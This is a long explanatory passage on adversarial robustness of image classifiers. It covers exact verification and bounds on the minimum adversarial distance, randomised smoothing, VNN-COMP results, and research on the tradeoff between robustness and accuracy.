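NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual problems are manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest for verifiers. The contest included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the thirteen tools solved all 100.

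### From yes or no to a distance

A verifier checks one distance at a time, but binary search can use a series of checks to find Δ(x). The search starts with the interval from 0 to the distance at which an attack has found an adversarial example. The verifier then checks the midpoint. If an adversarial example exists within that distance, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. Each check halves the interval, so six checks reduce a width of 0.042 to less than 0.001.

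For one aircraft input, Katz and colleagues took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within 0.05 and 609 seconds to prove that there is none within 0.025. Δ(x) is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and further checks could narrow this interval as much as needed.

The solver can also minimise the distance, with the change of label as a constraint. It then has no fixed δ to limit which ReLUs can switch, which makes the problem much harder. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could solve this version only for small MNIST networks. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) used a similar approach to compute minimum L∞ distances to a randomly chosen wrong label for 100 pictures of clothing. Restricting a small network to 50 of the 784 pixels raised the mean distance by almost 90% and lowered accuracy by less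 than 10%.

### Checking an attack against the true minimum

Exact distances can also be used to measure how good an attack is. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) took 10 MNIST test images and searched for the nearest input that the network would assign to each of the nine wrong labels, 90 searches in all. The network had three hidden layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. Each search started from an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used Reluplex to narrow the interval containing the smallest distance to less than 0.001.

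They repeated the searches in L1 and on a second network of the same design, trained adversarially. Many searches timed out, so the distances below are averages over those that finished. The last column shows the average of the percentage reductions from each search.

| Network and norm | Finished | Attack | Proven minimum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
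| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(L1 searches are slower because measuring the absolute change of each pixel takes an extra ReLU, 784 in total.)

In L∞, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average. This is good evidence that the upper bounds from strong attacks are not far off, at least on networks this small. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true nearest adversarial example was enough for the attack to avoid this, but random initial steps helped little.

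### What adversarial training achieved

The second network used a form of adversarial training that Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed in 2017. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the true label of x and E is the mean over training examples. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce it. In practice an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD, stands in for the inner maximum. It takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it.

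For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε lowers a positive score by ε‖w‖₁. For example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and g(x) = 5x₁ + 5 both give the input (3, 4) a score of 20, but at ε = 1 their worst scores are 13 and 15. The second classifier would therefore have a lower adversarial training loss on this input, although the ordinary training loss would be the same for both.

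The attack used in adversarial training may miss the worst perturbation for a deep network. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training then minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. Many defences had turned out to mask gradients, so it was reasonable to ask whether adversarial training moved the decision boundary at all.

Carlini and colleagues compared the two networks on the 35 pairs of image and wrong label for which the L∞ search finished on both. Adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result, because these are the true minimum distances. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the minimum distance was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

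The 35 pairs are not a representative sample, because the solved pairs had nearer errors on average. On the ordinary network, the mean distance found by the attack was 0.042 for the 38 pairs that finished and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. Over all 90 pairs, the smallest distances found average 0.061 on the ordinary network and 0.203 on the other, a factor of 3.3, but many of these distances are only upper bounds on the true minimum. None of these averages is ρ, which uses only the nearest of the nine wrong labels for each image.

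The guarantee also depends on the software. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors don't make it strictly sound.

Carlini and colleagues reason that a defence that doesn't work on a large dataset probably won't work on a small one either, so a test on a small network can show that it fails. This is plausible, and a defence that only masks gradients would have left the exact distances unchanged. But we can't infer the factor for a network with millions of weights from a factor of 4.2 on a network with 72 hidden units.

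### Lower bounds from slopes

A lower bound on Δ(x) usually takes far less work than the exact value. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the winning logit exceeds the next highest. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d never changes the difference between two logits by more than L·d. The number L is a Lipschitz constant, in effect a speed limit for the score differences. The margin must fall from m to 0 before the label can change, so

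Δ(x) ≥ m / L

Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both m and L by 100, so the bound m/L does not change. The scaling that made attacks on defensive distillation fail therefore does not affect this method. For a linear classifier with two classes, L is the dual norm of the weights and m/L is exactly Δ(x).

If the margin is 2 and L = 10, Δ(x) is at least 0.2. If an attack succeeds at 0.5 in the same norm, Δ(x) lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A better attack or a better proof can narrow this range. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) raised the lower bound by using the steepest slope near x instead of the steepest slope anywhere. With the same margin of 2, if the score differences change by at most 5 per unit of distance within 0.5 of x, Δ(x) is at least 2/5, or 0.4.

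The bound is loose when the slope is uneven. In the network with two ReLUs, the margin is 1 and the steepest slope in L∞ is 10, so the bound proves that the distance is at least 0.1. The true distance is 0.2 because the score doesn't start to fall until halfway to the boundary. The steepest slope of a large network is hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to limit how much each layer can enlarge a change and multiply those limits together. Here the first layer can double an L∞ change and the second can multiply it by 10, so the shortcut gives L = 20 and lowers the proven distance to 0.05.

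The popular tool CLEVER instead samples gradients around x and estimates the steepest slope from the largest ones. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) used CLEVER to estimate Δ(x) from below and attacks to bound it from above, and found that CLEVER performed worse than they expected. They stress that only the upper bound from the attacks is guaranteed, since CLEVER's sampling can miss the steepest point.

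### Lower bounds from relaxed constraints

Another family of methods starts from the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the simplest version, interval bound propagation, as the verifier of this kind that needs the least computation. It is sound, but it is not complete because it treats units as independent. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is at most 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 because each term alone can reach 1.

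A tighter method keeps the linear constraints but lets each on/off variable a take any value from 0 to 1. This replaces up to 2ⁿ cases with one linear program, but the program also allows outputs that the network can't produce. For a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1, it allows an output of 0.5 when the input is 0. The proof holds if this larger set contains no wrong label; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

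*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used binary search on ten MNIST images to compare the L∞ distance that could be proven safe with the distance at which PGD succeeded. The PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times the proven distance for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to make such proofs easier. The true distance could lie anywhere between the two, although Carlini and colleagues' 12% figure suggests that, on small networks, the proven distance is further from the true distance than the attack distance is.

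### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained a guarantee for networks of any size by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the label that the original network gives most often. If that label has a probability p above ½, no L2 perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64.

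The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If x is at distance D from the boundary, noise leaves x on the same side with probability Φ(D/σ), so the formula gives R = D. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary shape with the same p allows a smaller perturbation to change the smoothed label.

The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have an adversarial example right next to x, so R is not a lower bound on its Δ(x). The certificate also holds only with high probability, because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label and we accept a 0.1% chance of error, we can conclude only that p is above about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.8σ however far away the boundary is. Certifying a larger radius with the same number of copies requires more noise, which makes the images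 harder to recognise.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Exact methods have become much faster since Reluplex, which spent about 110 hours proving one property of 41 aircraft networks and timed out on four others. At the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools a year later. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors and, where the bounds are too loose, splits ReLUs into cases. Vibecheck, a close second, was written largely by an AI coding agent, Claude Code, over two months.

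The table gives the share of questions that the best tool settled, either by proof or by an adversarial example.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

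These questions concern fixed ranges of inputs, so the answers don't give Δ(x). The percentages depend heavily on which questions the organisers accepted. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out images that a simple bound can settle, so the tools score lower than they would on all images. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only a few pixels, so the perfect score doesn't mean the tools can verify large networks in general.

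The type of network matters as well as its size. α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of 200 questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, at an L∞ budget of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is hard to trust because the set excludes most images with known adversarial examples, so false proofs would rarely show up. On other sets, ACT gave ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

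Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks trained to make proofs easier, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the images that timed out gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

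| Data and L∞ budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

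At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. The wide network could still be more robust, because the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the standard network.

Fast bounds remain loose at larger distances. *E-Globe* (2026) compared several fast bounds with exact solutions on ten MNIST images and found relative errors in the margin as high as 9.69 at an L∞ radius of 0.1, but much smaller errors at 0.01. For L2 distances, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) found that the bounds from α-CROWN, one component of the winning tool, were extremely loose on large CIFAR-10 networks. Its own bounds were considerably closer to the values PGD reached. Both papers measure the gap in the margin at a fixed radius. The corresponding gap in Δ(x) depends on how steeply the margin falls as the radius grows.

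## Whether a classifier can be both accurate and consistent, 2018 to 2026

Networks that withstand larger changes usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. This was true of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues verified. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found the same pattern with adversarial training. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and measured robust accuracy at each training budget:

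| L∞ budget | Accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0% |

Ordinary training gave 92.20% accuracy. When half of the training images were unaltered, accuracy at the largest budget rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

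*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the L∞ distance needed to fool a classifier falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The attacks targeted the least likely class, so these distances are larger than Δ(x).

Such results can't show whether the conflict comes from the task itself or from the way people train networks.

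### Two sources of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error at ε = ordinary error + boundary error at ε

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. An input counts toward the robust error if the classifier mislabels it, or if the classifier labels it correctly but some allowed perturbation changes that label. These two cases can't overlap, so the robust error is the sum of their probabilities.

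The two terms match the two requirements of Papernot and colleagues. Ordinary error measures inaccuracy, and boundary error measures inconsistency around the inputs the classifier gets right. A constant function has no boundary error. The ink classifier for line images has no ordinary error, but its boundary error is 100% at any L∞ budget above 0.001.

In the earlier example of five images, one of which is mislabelled, the ordinary error is 20% at every budget. The boundary error is 20% at ε = 0.1 and 60% at ε = 0.3, so the robust error at ε = 0.3 is 80%.

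Zhang and colleagues turned the identity into a training method called TRADES. Its loss has one term that penalizes wrong labels and another that penalizes the difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its worst perturbed version. The second term is weighted by a constant and doesn't use the true label. They report robust accuracy of about 57% on a test where the best defence Athalye and colleagues had examined reached about 47%.

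The identity holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself imply a conflict. Both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an example in which they can't be. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches each time the input grows by ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. Here are the errors of a classifier that is always right and of one that labels everything positive:

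| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The always-right classifier scores so badly because robust error uses the corrupted-instance reading, which compares the classifier's label for the perturbed input with the true label of the original input. In this example, a perturbation of size ε can change the true label, so the measure counts the classifier's correct label for the perturbed input as an error. Under the error-region reading, its robust error would be zero. The perturbation budget in this example is too large for the task, and a convincing case for a conflict needs perturbations that don't change the true label.

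*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* offers a different formula, for a fixed kind of noise. If A is the accuracy and A* is the probability that the noise leaves the prediction unchanged, then accuracy on noisy inputs is

A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)

The second term counts wrong predictions that the noise corrects. The formula works for two classes if noise is equally likely to change right and wrong predictions. With A = 0.9 and A* = 0.8, it gives 74%. It also implies that when noise changes more than half of the predictions, a more accurate classifier does worse on noisy inputs. An attacker, however, has no reason to correct mistakes. If an attack changes 20% of all predictions, and only ones that were right, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, as Zhang and colleagues' identity implies.

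### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which any very accurate classifier must be easy to fool. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a normal random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

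Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y, three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature from a mean of 0.03y to a mean of −0.03y. Their average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so flipping its sign would require a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

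Could a cleverer combination of features do well on both counts? Tsipras and colleagues prove that it can't. If a classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, its robust accuracy at this budget is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

When the strong feature alone is 95% accurate (p = 0.95), a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that is at least 99% accurate therefore has robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is at least 96% accurate has at most 76%. For accuracy of at least 95%, the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

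The proof depends on inputs that no classifier can tell apart. If an input of class +1 has a correct strong feature and an attack reverses its weak features, it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must therefore answer "+1" equally often for both, which is right for the attacked input and wrong for the unaltered one. The strong feature is correct in 95% of attacked inputs and wrong in 5% of unaltered ones. If the classifier follows the strong feature in a fifth of these cases, it adds 1 percentage point to its ordinary error and 19 points to its robust accuracy. For the other 5% of attacked inputs, each added point of error raises robust accuracy by only one nineteenth of a point.

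More training data can't remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The conflict depends on the strong feature being imperfect, since with p = 1 that feature alone would give perfect accuracy and robust accuracy. The task also assumes that the weak features are independent, that their values overlap heavily between the classes, and that the attacker can shift all of them at once.

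Tsipras and colleagues found some of this in real images when they trained linear classifiers to separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. When they trained only on the most informative pixels and then added less informative ones, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### A limit for random bit strings

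Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier and every way of assigning the true labels when the inputs are n-bit strings drawn uniformly at random. They measure distance by the number of changed bits and use the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the changed string.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of all n-bit strings. For large n, changing at most 1.17√n bits per string is enough to raise its error to 50%, and changing at most 2.34√n is enough to raise it to 99%. For any n, the limits are 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

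The argument concerns how quickly a set of strings grows when we add all of its neighbours. A known theorem implies that the slowest-growing sets are balls, such as all strings with at most k ones, so a given number of errors is hardest to reach when they form a single ball. With n = 10,000, the number of ones in a random string has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so a ball with 1% of all strings contains those with at most about 4,884 ones. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and turning 116 ones into zeros, just over 1% of the bits, brings any of them into the ball.

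Greater accuracy raises the limit only slowly. For an error rate μ of at most one half, the number of changes that suffices for 50% error at any n is

√(n · ln(1/μ) / 2)

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this limit from 152 bits to 263 when n is 10,000. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict here, since a lower error rate permits greater distances and a classifier with no errors leaves none for an attacker to find. The result rules out a classifier that is slightly inaccurate but for which most inputs are still far from any error.

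Images are very different from random bits, which look like static. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds and the others proved by then don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

### How far apart the classes are

A perfectly accurate classifier can be fully consistent within ε only if differently labelled inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, an input halfway between two of them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this condition on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the L∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

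| Data | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual ε. The figures leave out a few SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

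Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is sufficient for a classifier to be both accurate and consistent. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can choose the class that contains the nearest possible input, as in the earlier example that copied the label of the most similar line image. After a perturbation smaller than r, an input is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. The same guarantee follows from the slope bound Δ(x) ≥ m/L. If a class's score is its distance from the input divided by r, the scores of two classes differ by at least 2 at an unaltered input, and the difference changes by at most 2/r per unit of distance, which gives Δ(x) ≥ r.

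The theorem doesn't contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because their classes overlap. The same input can come from either class, since the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value. Yang and colleagues also point out that the conflict arises only when ε is at least the distance between the class means of each weak feature, whereas the perturbations usually allowed for images are well below the measured separation between classes. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not intrinsically conflict in image classification.

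That conclusion goes further than the measurements support, because the theorem concerns all possible inputs and the table covers only the images in four collections. Yang and colleagues note that these collections are clean and mostly lack dogs that look like cats.

Separation is also a weak property in high dimensions. When Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell to 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, both still more than twice the usual ε. A classifier that is accurate and consistent on those images therefore exists even when the labels are meaningless, though nobody could learn to predict such labels for new images. Separation alone therefore doesn't show that anyone can find a suitable classifier from a training set.

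*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied a similar test to 13 datasets and found that only eight were fully separated. The other five contained examples with nearly the same features but different labels. In the worst case, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the rest. Most of these overlaps occurred in datasets with binary features.

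In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound the distance between the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the more probable label. They don't restrict the shape of the classifier. For perturbations up to size ε, the Hausdorff distance between the two, roughly the furthest that any part of one lies from the other, is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. The distance therefore shrinks to zero as ε does. But the result doesn't bound the error rate, and it leaves out a constant factor, so it can't be used to calculate how many more images a network will mislabel at ε = 8/255.

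### Data, training or architecture

Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary network designs can represent an accurate and consistent classifier for CIFAR-10 by adding the test images to the training set. The resulting network was 100% accurate on the test images and had 99.99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. On MNIST and SVHN, robust accuracy was 99.98% and 99.90%. Unless the attack missed errors, these results show that standard designs can fit the labels consistently around these images. They don't show how well the networks classify new images, because the networks were trained on the test set.

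Training without the test images gives very different results. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.031, with robust accuracy measured by a ten-step gradient attack.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
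| TRADES, high weight on consistency | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Adversarial training almost solves the problem on images the network has seen, but the network scores 50 points lower on new ones. It has learned to be consistent around its training images, but has not learned a rule that makes it consistent around others. This suggests a shortage of data or a poor training method, though a different architecture might also generalise better from the same images.

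Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to discourage memorising. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's test accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 33 points to 8, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from about 88% to 70%. Because the network with dropout no longer fits even its training images robustly, better generalisation alone would not be enough to make it robust. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and with plain adversarial training robust accuracy fell slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run.

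Theoretical work supports the view that a shortage of training data may be to blame. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and others that, in some tasks, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, even when a classifier exists that is both. Salvatore and colleagues note that the leading defences now train on extra images from generative models, which suggests that more data also helps in practice.

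But more data doesn't necessarily remove the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and with the full datasets adversarial training reduced accuracy. They suggest that when a sample is too small to train a good ordinary classifier, the perturbed images may help by acting as extra training data. They used no more images than the existing datasets contain, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a hundred times as many.

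### Classifiers that are too consistent

In all of these results, a change in the classifier's label within ε counts as a failure, which is right only if the true label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite failure, in which a small change turns an image into another digit but the classifier still gives the old label. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example.

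The researchers made some examples automatically. They took an MNIST test image and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test image towards that image as far as the budget allowed. For L0, they also grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and kept the changes in only some clusters. One of the researchers made further examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the L∞ budget.

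Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Norm and budget | Success, automatic | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An L∞ budget of 0.4 is very large for MNIST. It can fade full ink from 1 to 0.6 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.4, leaving a faint stroke on a grey background. It is also too large for any classifier to be correct at every point within 0.4 of every training image, because the separation figures show that two training images with different labels are only 0.737 apart, less than twice 0.4.

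Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks' predictions matched the new human labels on the successful automatic examples. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched on 33% and an adversarially trained one's on 0%. At 0.4, the undefended network's matched on 51%, while those of Binary-ABS, a defence that had shown 60% robust accuracy at that budget, matched on 8%. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one.

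A proof of robustness does not prevent this failure. One network in the study had a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On all 100 automatic examples for that budget, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original test label 96% of the time and agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The certificate is correct, since the network's label does not change within 0.4 of most test images, but in many of these cases the label should have changed.

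Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can be this consistent and still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains features that predict the label and are hard to alter, but have little to do with what makes an image a particular digit. For example, the number of pixels darker than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it holds up surprisingly well under any L∞ change of 0.4. MNIST images vary too little for reliance on such a feature to hurt test accuracy. Rotating and shifting the training images made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained to withstand large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

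Choosing a smaller ε doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel distances don't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of 19 in L2, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. With a single L2 limit, a classifier must either keep the goldfinch label for the pineapple or risk changing its label because of the noise. They also prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task, because with such a distance one could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

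Their evidence that current methods trade one failure for the other is strongest on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks then withstood large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite a finding that L∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, can reliably fool human labellers. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) later found that the automatic method mislabels some of its examples. With human labels instead, a network trained on both kinds of adversarial example at once was relatively robust to both. The conflict may therefore result partly from training against only one kind.

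A larger Δ(x) is therefore not always better. Δ(x) should equal the distance at which the true label changes. Correcting the fruit-sorting machine's threshold from 3 to 9 improved the machine, even though it reduced Δ(x) from 7 to 1 for the fruit with a reading of 10.

### The region behind each label

Salvatore and colleagues study the conflict by examining which inputs a network assigns to each class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and change its pixels in the direction that raises the class's probability until it passes 0.9.

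They summarise how widely these samples spread with the participation ratio:

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

The λⱼ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, one for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d = k. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give d ≈ 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

For the conventionally trained network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, d is about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in each class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The network assigns high confidence to a very large range of images that look like noise to people. On ImageNet, the regions of another conventionally trained network have a d above 130,000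 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

Their explanation for adversarial examples is that a region spread in almost every direction must pass close to every image, including images of other classes. To make this precise, they model the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. A random point's expected squared distance to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

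where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and each one adds 1/6. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

This shows the direction of the effect but not its size. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, or about 3 when squared, and even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much further away than that.

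Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. As predicted, more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and regions of lower dimension were further from random starting images. The most robust networks still had a d of about 250, far above the 10 for the photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer, dogs and horses, the samples began to look like the animals. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

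The correlations are clear, but there are several reasons for caution about the cause:

- Robust training could reduce the dimension as a side effect, or some third property could change both. None of the 18 networks had training aimed at lowering the dimension.
- The cut-off of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly labelled images a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary ones. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant would change which images pass 0.9 without changing any Δ(x).
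- The sampling stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. If that takes only a small change, the sample is still mostly the original noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A short distance therefore produces a high measured dimension almost automatically.
- Most distances start from noise and not from photographs. A check on one class found that the two kinds of distance were closely related across networks.

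The comparison with photographs is also imperfect. People would still recognise a cat after someone added a little noise to its picture, and such noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people would call cats is much larger than the set of cat photographs in CIFAR-10. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training networks, without adversarial examples, to shrink their confident regions and measuring whether Δ(x) grows.

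## From one average distance to the whole robustness curve, 2017 to 2026

The papers on DeepFool and defensive distillation summarised robustness as an average distance. Most researchers now report robust accuracy at one agreed perturbation limit. For CIFAR-10, this is usually an L∞ change of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to move by up to eight brightness steps.

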